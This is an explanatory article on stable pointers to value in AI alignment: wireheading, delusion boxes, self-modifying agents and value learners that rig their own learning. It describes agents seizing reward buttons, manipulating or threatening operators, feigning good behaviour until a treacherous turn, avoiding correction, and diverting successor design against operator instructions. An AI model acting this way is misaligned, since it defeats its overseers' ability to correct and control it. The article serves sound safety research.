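# Stable pointers to value: how a stronger agent can be made to pursue what its principal values

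## A principal, a stronger successor and the goal to be handed over

A stable pointer to value is an indirect reference that directs a more capable agent to what its principal values, without giving that agent a reason to tamper with whatever the reference leads to. A principal needs one when it hands work to an agent cleverer than itself and cannot write down everything it wants. Most of the research comes from AI safety, where a human hands work to a machine, but any agent that expects to learn and change faces the same difficulty.

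The usual illustration is a button. In the version in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, programmers who cannot state their goals press a button whenever a learning machine does something they like. Each press is a reward, and the machine does whatever it expects to bring the most reward. The programmers hope that it will work out what pleases them. A weak machine can get presses only by pleasing them, but a machine clever enough to take over the button can do so and then no longer needs to please anyone. Demski and Garrabrant call this wireheading.

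Their machine is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those that a short program can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected value of

$$r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m,$$

the rewards from the present step *k* to the last step *m*. The sum holds numbers and no record of how they came about. Suppose 1,000 steps remain, and honest service would earn a press worth 1 in 700 of them. A plan to seize the button that works nine times in ten, and earns nothing when it fails, has an expected total of 900. The machine needs no malice to prefer it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, put the question himself: would AIXI manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward? It stood in a list of questions about AIXI's behavior, most of which Hutter regarded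 as open.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the case with a grizzly bear that performs for fish and loses interest in the games once it understands where the fish come from. It adds that the temptation is large because an obedient machine earns reward only when it satisfies a request, while a machine in control of its reward can have the maximum at every step, indefinitely. To keep that reward coming, the machine would also have to secure electricity and spare parts and stop its operators from interfering, so it would try to control its surroundings. Operators who notice the plan early can stop it, so the machine does best to behave well until they no longer can and then act, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Good behavior in training is therefore weak evidence that such a machine will behave well later.

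The obvious repairs are not enough. Demski and Garrabrant imagine building the button into the machine as a sealed box, perhaps an intelligent one that works out what rewards humans would want to give and punishes any attempt to modify it. A machine that seeks high output from the box still has an incentive to break in. Demski (2018) explains in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that punishment cannot solve this because the designer would have to know in advance everything that needs punishing, and the machine keeps getting smarter while the reward circuit stays the same. If humans hold the button instead, they must recognize every attempt to take it from them or to manipulate them.

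All this assumes a machine that maximizes the reward signal. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, points out that the same history of rewards also fits the interpretation that reward comes from doing the task well, and that a machine might adopt the intended values by learning this interpretation. But it will usually predict the rewards slightly less accurately than the interpretation that includes the button. The button case is therefore an argument about what reward maximization implies, and which interpretation a trained system ends up with is an empirical question.

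### The basic terms

Suppose a farmer builds a machine to run the farm. The farmer is the *principal*, the agent whose values the work should serve. The machine is the *successor*, the more capable agent that a principal builds, trains or grows into.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The farmer's might give 10 to a good harvest from healthy soil, 4 to a good harvest that ruins the soil, and 0 to a failed harvest. Since no plan has a certain result, an agent compares plans by *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is:

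$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where *a* is a plan and *o* runs over its possible outcomes. A plan with even chances of 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, and beats a plan that yields 4 for certain.

A *reward signal* is a number sent to an agent as evidence of how well it is doing. For example, the machine might receive 1 when the farmer presses the button and 0 otherwise. Utility is assigned to the state of the farm, while the signal is an event in a wire that is also on the farm and within the machine's reach.

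A *world model* is an agent's internal account of what exists and how it behaves. The machine uses its world model to predict, for example, how far the water table will fall if it pumps for a week. A *latent variable* is a quantity in a world model that the agent infers but never observes. For example, the farmer judges soil health from color, worms and yields, and cares about it more than about any of those signs. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values generally depend on latent variables, which raises the question of what these variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model.

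### Robust delegation

Demski and Garrabrant treat the button as one instance of a wider problem that they call robust delegation. The problem was first set out in *Robust Delegation*, a 2018 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked. An initial agent wants a more intelligent successor to help with its goals. The initial agent holds all the power at first, in the sense that it decides exactly what the successor will be like, but once the successor exists, power shifts to the successor because it is so much smarter. The initial agent must choose a design that will robustly optimize its goals, even though it cannot state them in full.

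In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares writes that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", and that what people formally specify can be a poor match for what they intend. Soares's example is a system told to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body. This instruction leaves open how the system may get its laboratories, money and test subjects. A person given the same job would fill in these limits without noticing. The omissions may do little harm when optimization is weak, but small errors in a goal matter a great deal when the optimizer is strong, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it.

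The initial agent may still need to delegate if it cannot reach its goals by itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats the choice as a comparison of expected utilities. A principal who does the work herself faces problems drawn from a distribution $\mu_{\text{self}}$, while a more capable delegate, which has greater reach, faces problems drawn from a different distribution, $\mu_{\text{delegate}}$. She should delegate if the delegate's choices on its problems are worth more to her, on average, than her own choices on hers. A somewhat misaligned delegate can pass that test if its reach gives it good enough opportunities. But to apply the test she needs some estimate of how the delegate will choose, and she has none when the delegate reasons in ways she cannot follow.

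Demski and Garrabrant describe three forms of the problem. The form that gets the most attention is the AI alignment problem, in which a human builds an AI system and wants to be able to trust it with human goals.

In another form of the problem, an agent has to trust its own future self. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* describes the predecessor and successor as usually the same agent at different times, able to modify itself. A set of properties "tiles" if, when both have it, no self-modification will change it. The agent has to trust its wiser future self without foreseeing every decision, because an agent that could foresee them all would already be as wise. Similarly, someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route and leaves the individual steps to their future self. The agent needs reasons to believe that its future self will apply its intelligence to the present self's goals,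 a criterion that Demski and Garrabrant call Vingean reflection.

In the remaining, harder form, an AI system builds a successor more intelligent than itself, and the result must still be trustworthy and helpful. The goal then passes through an intermediary that may have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its AI systems, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that gave language models influence over how their successors would be built. Models without special training left the successor to the human operator in 96% of cases. Other models were trained to hold a particular conception of what they were. When a successor could share that conception, such as having a certain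 goal, they made the successor their own continuation about half the time, against the operator's instruction. Most of the time they also gave the successor their own self-conception. The researchers instilled these self-conceptions deliberately, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary models would do this, but they show that a system can divert the handover when it regards its successor as itself.

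Demski and Garrabrant suggest royal succession, or any organization that must keep to its purpose after its founders have gone, as examples that don't involve AI. They also warn against treating the three forms as separate problems. For an agent that is part of its environment, its future self is another part of that environment, so building a successor that shares its goals is much like keeping its own goals the same.

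Even a successor that is entirely willing to help has a problem, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to that of an adult trying to help a toddler optimize the toddler's goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as optimizing anything, or may want things that make sense only within a picture of the world that the adult knows to be wrong. The adult can also get the toddler to seem to want almost anything by setting up the questions in the right way. Demski and Garrabrant have no general answer to what the adult should do to count as serving the toddler's goals, so they say that the trouble is not only that a successor might be malicious: "we don't even know what it means not to be". In the research statement on the *Abram Demski* page of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, Demski still sees "fundamental unknowns" in how one agent can trust another.

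### Naming a goal and using it

A principal can hand over a reference to its values even if it cannot hand over the values themselves. A traveller told to go to "the largest city in Peru" can get to Lima even if neither the traveller nor the person giving directions knows the city's name. Similarly, "what the farmer wants" refers to a utility function that nobody has written out. Demski (2021) notes that such a reference can be short. A successor whose goal is to cooperate with a certain human can start out knowing very little about what that human values, and learn the rest.

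Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, and references make the two easy to confuse. "Lima lies near the sea" uses the word "Lima" to talk about a city. "'Lima' has four letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. Someone who tried to improve the city by changing the spelling of its name would be confusing the two.

An agent can make the corresponding mistake with a function. Suppose the farmer installs a box that inspects the farm and puts out a score from 0 to 10. The successor's instructions might mention the box's function: make whatever the box outputs as high as possible. Or the successor might use the function, by predicting the outcome of each plan and running that outcome through the scoring rule as it stands today:

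$$\text{mention: } \max_a \; E[\text{what the box will output after } a]$$

$$\text{use: } \max_a \; E[U_{\text{box}}(\text{outcome of } a)]$$

An agent could tend the fields, which would lead to a farm that the box scores at 8, or rewire the box to show 10 and let the fields dry out. The agent that maximizes the box's future output prefers rewiring because 10 is higher than 8. The agent that applies today's rule gives a farm with dead fields and an altered box a 0, so it tends the fields. Agents of the second kind are called observation-utility agents, and they have no motive to seize the signal.

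That solves the problem only if someone can supply the right scoring rule, and the farmer cannot. The successor has to aim at a rule it does not yet have, under some description such as "whatever the farmer values", so it is again mentioning the rule rather than using it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest in a footnote that the whole difficulty may be a use/mention violation, since the agent has to use the utility function and something goes wrong when it refers to it indirectly. They add that this diagnosis does not obviously lead to a solution.

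They therefore require a stable pointer to be an "indirect reference to values not directly available to be optimized" that does not encourage the successor to hack the place where those values are stored. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A button refers to values that nobody has written down, but it gives the successor a reason to seize it. A fixed scoring rule removes the motive to seize a signal, but its author must already have written the values into it. To meet both requirements, the successor has to treat the farmer's judgement as its best evidence of what is good, yet gain nothing by changing that judgement. This must remain true as the successor becomes more capable, because a pointer that holds only while the successor is too weak to interfere has the same flaw as the button.

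A pointer can fail in three ways. First, the successor may seize the signal, as when it takes over the button. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because applying the utility function directly removes the motive. Second, the successor may influence the person, for instance by getting the farmer to want something easier to provide. Demski calls this the hard problem. Third, the principal's concepts may not carry over to the successor. If it models the ground as minerals, water and several thousand species of microbe, it may find nothing in its model that corresponds to "soil health", and wanting to serve the farmer will not be enough for it to work out what to use instead.

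## Maximizing a reward signal and evaluating outcomes directly

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Dewey proposed a decision rule that scores outcomes directly instead of maximizing a reward signal, and that differs from AIXI's rule in one term.

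Write $h_{<k}$ for the agent's history so far, meaning every action it has taken and every observation it has received before the present step *k*. Write $h$ for a complete history that runs on to the last step *m*. In simplified notation, a reward maximizer such as AIXI chooses its next action by

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$$

and an observation-utility agent by

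$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} U(h)\; P(h \mid h_{<k}, a).$$

In both rules, $\arg\max_a$ picks the action *a* that maximizes the sum, which runs over every complete history that might follow. $P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$ is the probability the agent's world model gives to history *h* if the agent takes action *a* now and keeps choosing in the same way. The reward maximizer multiplies this probability by the rewards in *h*, which are part of its own predicted observations. The observation-utility agent multiplies it by $U(h)$, the number its built-in utility function gives to the whole history.

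Suppose a box watches a machine work and sends it a reward, and the machine has two plans:

| Plan | True value of the outcome, by the box's present rule | Reward the machine would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rewire the box | 0 | 1 |

The reward maximizer compares the numbers in the last column and rewires the box. The observation-utility agent uses the box's present rule as its *U*, so it compares the numbers in the middle column and does the task. If rewiring works with probability *p* and earns nothing when it fails, the reward maximizer prefers it whenever *p* is above 0.8. The observation-utility agent does the task whatever *p* is, because it values the outcome of trying to rewire the box at 0 whether or not the rewiring succeeds.

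Both agents correctly predict that the rewired box would show 1 from then on. The observation-utility agent scores that future with *U*, which gives no points for the reading, and nobody has done the task. The reading could count in the plan's favor only if the agent scored the plan with the function that the plan installs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, express this difference as a change of subscript. If $R(S_t; \Theta)$ is the reward that a function with settings $\Theta$ gives to the state of the world at time *t*, an ordinary reward maximizer adds up $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, using the settings in place at each future time. Their "current-RF" agent adds up $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, using the settings in place now. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2007), a design for a program that can rewrite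 any part of its own code.

Given the right function, Dewey's rule solves the easy problem of wireheading without any list of forbidden ways to interfere with the box.

### Delusion boxes

The function still needs an input, and in Dewey's rule that input is actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The car has falsified the evidence that its goal function uses without changing the goal itself.

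*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a *delusion box*, a device that feeds an agent false observations that the agent chooses. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program, and the environment's output passes through that program before it reaches the agent. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent may replace it with any other.

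A reward maximizer programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. It does not need to be sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau show that if its honest work brings an average reward of $\bar r$, it will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2 - \bar r)$, if not sooner. For the machine above, with an honest reward of 0.8, this threshold is about 0.83.

Their goal-seeking agent is closer to Dewey's design. It has no reward signal, only a built-in function that gives 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each further step halves the value of success, so the agent prefers to reach the goal quickly. Suppose it would take ten steps to reach the goal honestly, while three well-chosen observations would satisfy the function. Faking those observations is then worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, where *P* is the agent's probability that the box exists,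 and honest work is worth $2^{-10}$. The agent uses the box once *P* exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. It also does itself more damage than the reward maximizer does, because it has to falsify its observations of the world, while the reward maximizer can falsify the reward and keep observing the world.

Ring and Orseau tried two more designs. An agent designed to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. An agent designed to learn as much as possible does not use the box constantly, because it learns little from a sequence it wrote itself. Of the four designs, only this knowledge-seeking agent behaves as intended, but a principal usually wants more than knowledge.

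A designer may be able to avoid this problem with Dewey's function, because it depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations, whereas the goal-seeker's depends on observations alone. The designer could write a *U* that gives a low score to any history in which the agent tampers with its inputs. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy, a rule that picks an action for every history, reliably does the task. The function gives a high score for as long as the agent has followed that policy. In their example, an agent on a small grid is supposed to bring a diamond to a goal area, but it can also tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The function gives a high score only if the agent steps up once, moves right and then stops. They point out that a designer who knew enough to write this function could more easily program the policy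 directly.

### Scoring the inferred world

Another approach is to apply the utility function to whatever lies behind the observations. AIXI considers every program *q* that might be producing what it observes. *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore passes the program to the utility function, as $U(q, \text{actions})$, and weights the result by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length. A world with a bridge and a world with a film of a bridge can produce the same observations, but they are different programs and can receive different scores. The post concludes that this removes the danger of wireheading, and that *U* only has to work out everything that happens in a program and decide how desirable it is. That is a difficult task, because *U* might receive any program.

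Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has a more workable version. The agent spends a training period learning a model *q* of its environment. It then scores a history by

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z),$$

where *z* runs over the possible internal states of the model. In other words, the agent asks how likely each state of the world is, given everything it has seen and done, and averages the scores of those states. The designer cannot know in advance what the model will look like, so the utility function contains a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent has to find the part of its learned model that fits.

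Hibbard works through a small example in which the environment has three on-off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. They step through a repeating sequence, except that *s* takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent observes *s* and *v* but never *r*, and it earns 1 whenever its action matches *r*. It can infer *r*, because *r* always copies the value *s* had one step earlier. The agent also has a switch that replaces both observations with values it chooses.

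Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model leaves the switch alone, because false observations cannot change *r* and would keep the agent from tracking *r* after the sequence slips. In a second example, the target variable is predictable on three steps out of four and random on the fourth, so an agent that keeps observing averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, while an agent that blinds itself averages 0.5.

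These agents avoid the delusion box because they need information from their observations. Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, although it would also have nothing to gain from the box. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concludes that if the delusion box is the right way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents without reward signals, model-based utility is a way to avoid wireheading.

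Demski divides the delusion-box problem into an easy part and a hard part, as with wireheading. Model-based utility solves the easy part. An agent that knows about the box will not plan to enter it, and if it enters by accident and knows it has done so, it will assign no value to being inside. The hard part is that nobody can give an agent a perfect model of the real world. An imperfect model may contain situations that work like delusion boxes but that the agent cannot recognize, and Demski leaves open how to guarantee that an agent avoids them.

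Connecting a utility function to the model is also difficult. *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers teaching a machine to build bridges from labelled examples, using a classifier that judges the state of the machine's model instead of its camera image. The machine would then reject a plan to show its camera a film of a bridge, because that plan involves no physical bridge. But people supplied the labels, so the concept "situations that people labelled as bridge-building when training this system" fits the examples at least as well as the intended concept. More examples cannot rule it out, because that would take an example whose label differs from the one people gave it.

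Even a correct connection may not last. Hibbard expects agents to keep learning, and accepts that a specification may come to match a different part of the model, or nothing in it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads these pairs would then encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its old model, or to change the reward function to match any new one. So scoring the inferred world deals with false observations, but it makes the goal depend on how the agent represents the world.

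### Agents that can rewrite their own goal

An agent that can reprogram itself can also get a high score by replacing *U*. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* by giving every action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the agent's utility function or policy for the next step. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility function to "return 1", after which every position counts as a complete success.

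Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates plans. It can score future events with its present utility function or with the one it will have by then. It can also expect its later actions to follow its present policy or the policy that it will have after any changes. The 2016 paper compares three combinations:

| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy assumed for later actions | Effect |
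|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | The agent wants to rewrite its goal |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | The agent is indifferent and may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | The agent avoids harmful changes but resists correction |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug to set its utility to 1 for all possible histories. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps, so no plan can be worth more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The change gives the agent this maximum whatever then happens on the board. In the worst case, the agent afterwards cares only about surviving to keep receiving this utility, and might be hard to stop.

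The ignorant agent is perhaps the more instructive failure, because it evaluates the future with its present utility function, as Dewey's rule requires. But it wrongly assumes that it will keep playing good chess however it modifies itself. It rates a move that also sets its utility to 1 exactly as highly as the same move without the change, so it may make either, and can ruin itself by accident without any desire to cheat.

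The realistic agent avoids both mistakes. It foresees that with a utility of 1 for everything it would stop trying to win, and its present function counts that as a loss. Everitt and colleagues prove that whatever policy such an agent later adopts, the actions it takes are as good, by the original utility function, as those its original policy would have chosen. The theorem has conditions:

- The initial policy must be optimal under the realistic value function.
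- Neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about what it will observe may depend on which self-modifications it has made.
- The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so a later policy may be bad in situations that it should never encounter.

The proof is by induction. Suppose a new policy would act worse than the original one after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so adopting this policy lowers its expected utility, and an optimal agent will not adopt it. The same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The designer does not have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. A similar earlier result by Hibbard assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem drops this assumption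 and holds for every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

Everitt and colleagues later split the second condition into three assumptions: the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, it carries no information about how the world will develop, and it evaluates states of the world, not future reward functions. When all three hold, an agent of the realistic kind would influence its reward function only to preserve it. The assumptions can fail, for example, when other parties can inspect the agent's goal, because the agent might then change the goal to convince them that it will cooperate.

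The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it covers only changes to the agent itself. The chess player will not rewrite its utility function, but as Everitt and colleagues note, the theorem does not rule out the player altering the chessboard program to report wins. This is the delusion box problem again, so an agent needs both foresight about its own changes and a utility function that false observations cannot satisfy.

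### Whether the category is empty

One objection is that every agent is an observation-utility agent. For any policy, one can define a utility function that gives 1 if the latest action is the one the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal for that function, as noted in the 2016 paper, at least when the agent cannot modify itself. This construction explains nothing, since one has to run the policy to find out what the function rewards, but it does show that an observation-utility agent can behave in any way.

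A simpler and more troubling case is when $U(h)$ is the sum of the rewards in *h*. The two decision rules at the start of this section are then identical. An agent with this *U* does not want to change its utility function, but it still rewires the box because that function gives rewiring a score of 1.

The translation also seems to work in the other direction, since defining the final reward as $U(h)$ gives a reward maximizer, but the agent would again have a signal to seize. Rewards in AIXI's framework come from the environment, so something outside the agent would have to calculate $U(h)$ and send it the result.

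So the objection is correct that the form of the rule doesn't by itself make an agent safe. The second rule removed the motive to rewire the box because its particular function scored the task and gave no weight to the signal. Dewey's rule lets the designer supply such a function, whereas a reward maximizer has only the sum of its rewards to maximize.

### Who supplies the function

Someone still has to write *U*, and the principal cannot. Everitt and colleagues concede that an agent's refusal to rewrite its goal is of little use if the goal was bad from the start. The 2019 paper also leaves open how to specify a good reward function.

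A bad reward function also becomes harder to repair. In another of the 2019 paper's grid examples, the designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, its function switches to the correct one. Two tiles can also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reward maximizer uses the tiles to make both rewarding and then collects everything. An agent that evaluates the future with its present function, and foresees how a new function would change its behavior, leaves the tiles alone. But it also avoids the user and gathers rocks. It avoids the user for the same reason it would refuse to rewire a box, which is that a future self with different goals would do worse by its present standard.

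The same difficulty affects designs in which the agent is meant to improve its goal over time. If learning means replacing one utility function with a better one, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. Dewey proposed keeping the decision rule fixed and including uncertainty about the utility function in it. A value learner starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and gives more weight to those the evidence favors, so it does not treat learning more about what its principal wants as a change of goal.

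## Learning values from evidence without steering the evidence

Dewey's value learner follows the same rule as an observation-utility agent, but with a pool of candidate utility functions in place of one. Write $P(U \mid h)$ for the probability that candidate *U* is the right one, given the complete history *h*. The agent chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

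The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for a possible future, using the weights the agent would have at the end of that future, after seeing all the evidence in it.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains the reason for using future weights with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The drone thinks both equally likely and can ask the customer. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1, a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. By the drone's present weights, either destination is worth 0.5 whatever the customer answers, so asking lowers the total to 0.4 and the drone never asks. If it instead uses the weights it will hold after the answer, asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it asks. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove more generally that, under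 broad conditions, an agent gains expected utility by pausing to refine its values.

But future weights also give the agent a reason to choose its evidence. Suppose the customer's home is so far away that the sandwich arrives cold, and a correct delivery there is worth only 0.4. The customer would answer truthfully, while the office receptionist tells everyone that the customer is at work. If the drone's learning rule takes every answer at face value, its options compare as follows:

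- Asking the customer is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6.
- Asking the receptionist is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The drone asks the receptionist and flies to the office, where half the time nobody is waiting. It has steered itself towards evidence for the easier goal. The forum post proposes testing such designs by asking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains.

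### Two readings of Dewey's rule

Demski says Dewey's design lets an agent learn its goal without an incentive to make that goal turn out to be easy. Whether this is right depends on where $P(U \mid h)$ comes from.

It is right if $P(U \mid h)$ belongs to the same probability distribution as the agent's predictions, and the right utility function is a fact that the agent cannot change. The drone then knows that the receptionist would say "at work" in either case, so by Bayes' rule the answer leaves the probability at 0.5. The best it can do after asking the receptionist is to fly to the office, which is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Asking the customer is still worth 0.6, so the drone does that.

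An agent can gain by steering the evidence if $P(U \mid h)$ comes from a separate learning module with its own rules. The agent can use its world model to predict what the module will learn from each kind of evidence, then plan to supply whatever evidence leads to the highest score.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, prove that an agent whose beliefs about value are part of its general beliefs is indifferent between two policies that produce the same actions and observations but different data about value. Such an agent has no direct incentive to corrupt the data. They also give a counterexample in which a module looks up each history in a table of ratings. If all true ratings are below 1/2 and a discount factor of 0.9 applies to each step, an honest policy is worth at most 5, while a policy that keeps writing a rating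 of 1 into the table for the current history is worth 10.

Dewey attached a condition that amounts to the first case. The probabilities over utility functions must be well-behaved, or the agent could deliberately raise one of them. Demski also recognizes the difficulty in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, which points out that someone still has to define how much the human likes a plan, and that the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to.

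Putting everything into one distribution also has drawbacks. The agent needs a likelihood, a rule for how probable each piece of evidence would be if a given utility function were right. Everitt and colleagues explain that the designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the right function or the true rewards and so cannot learn the rule from data. A common choice assumes that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this does not describe data that the agent has tampered with. Even with a good likelihood, an agent may seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcibly interrogating the user. Everitt and Hutter add that engineers find it convenient to build systems from separate components, and that full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation.

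### Conservation of expected ethics

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) calls the drone's behavior motivated value selection. The agent manipulates the process by which it learns its values, so its current values partly determine its future ones. In Armstrong's example, taken from a comedy sketch, an agent thinks baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is good.

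If the agent judges its later actions by its present values, it expects 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 from asking. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so, like the drone that refuses to learn, it does not ask. Dewey's rule avoids this mistake, but the agent will still not ask if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1. Without asking, the agent would still give each answer a probability of 0.5, so three deaths would still be worth 1.5. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have been eager to ask and would have given up some utility to get the answer.

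Ordinary beliefs do not work like this. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will prove a claim should believe the claim today. Armstrong requires the same of beliefs about value, for every candidate *U* and every action *a*:

$$E[P_{\text{later}}(U) \mid a] = P_{\text{now}}(U).$$

Under *conservation of expected ethics*, an action may lead to observations that change the agent's beliefs about value, but it must not change what those beliefs will be on average. If the two answers are equally likely, asking can move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already give "cake" a probability of 1, so it gains nothing by not asking.

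Armstrong shows that this is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, because it will make three of whatever is easy. Now a reliable source is about to tell it that the right goal is the hard one. After hearing this, it would make one of the hard thing, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the average probability of "cake" stays at 0.5, because cake and death are equally likely to be the hard one. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact *f*:

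$$E[P_{\text{later}}(U \mid f) \mid a] = P_{\text{now}}(U \mid f).$$

Given that deaths are easy, for example, the agent must already believe that cakes are right, whether or not it listens. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful. The rest of the 2015 paper develops a different approach called indifference, in which the agent gains nothing from a change of goal.

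### Rigging and influencing a learning process

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have when an agent learns its goal while pursuing it. A learning process here is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over candidate reward functions.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right function depends only on the environment, and the history merely helps the agent work out which environment it is in:

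$$P(U \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(U \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ runs over the possible environments. A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change the utility function it will end up with on average. That average is

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U,$$

and it must be the same for every policy $\pi$, at the start and from any later point. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change what the agent expects to believe about its environment.

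In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier and earns 10, while medicine earns 1. The same learning process can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the parents might say:

| The parents' answers | What the child controls by choosing whom to ask | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with even odds of either answer | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
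| Each has even odds of either answer, independently | The answer in some worlds, but not the overall odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer | Riggable |

In the middle case, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the child cannot make banking more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about that world settles the right career, because such a fact would have to agree with both answers.

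An agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss. The child in the last row would still ask the mother if doing so took away 1 point, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Asking the father would have been better by either career's standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that for every riggable process, the utility functions can be relabelled so that an optimal agent would accept one.

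Unriggable processes still allow other kinds of manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can swap the goals so that it scores when its opponent wins. The average goal is an even mix of "white wins" and "black wins" with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The swap keeps the overall odds of each goal the same but reverses the odds given the flip's result, which is the gap Armstrong found with the cakes.

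Unriggability and uninfluenceability are mathematically closer than the chess case suggests. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that gives the same average function after every history and therefore the same optimal behavior. For the child in the middle row, the construction makes the right function 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's when both parents would say "banker", and an even mix when they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", these average out to the banker's function. But neither parent meant anything like this, so the fact that fixes the goal also has to be the one the principal had in mind.

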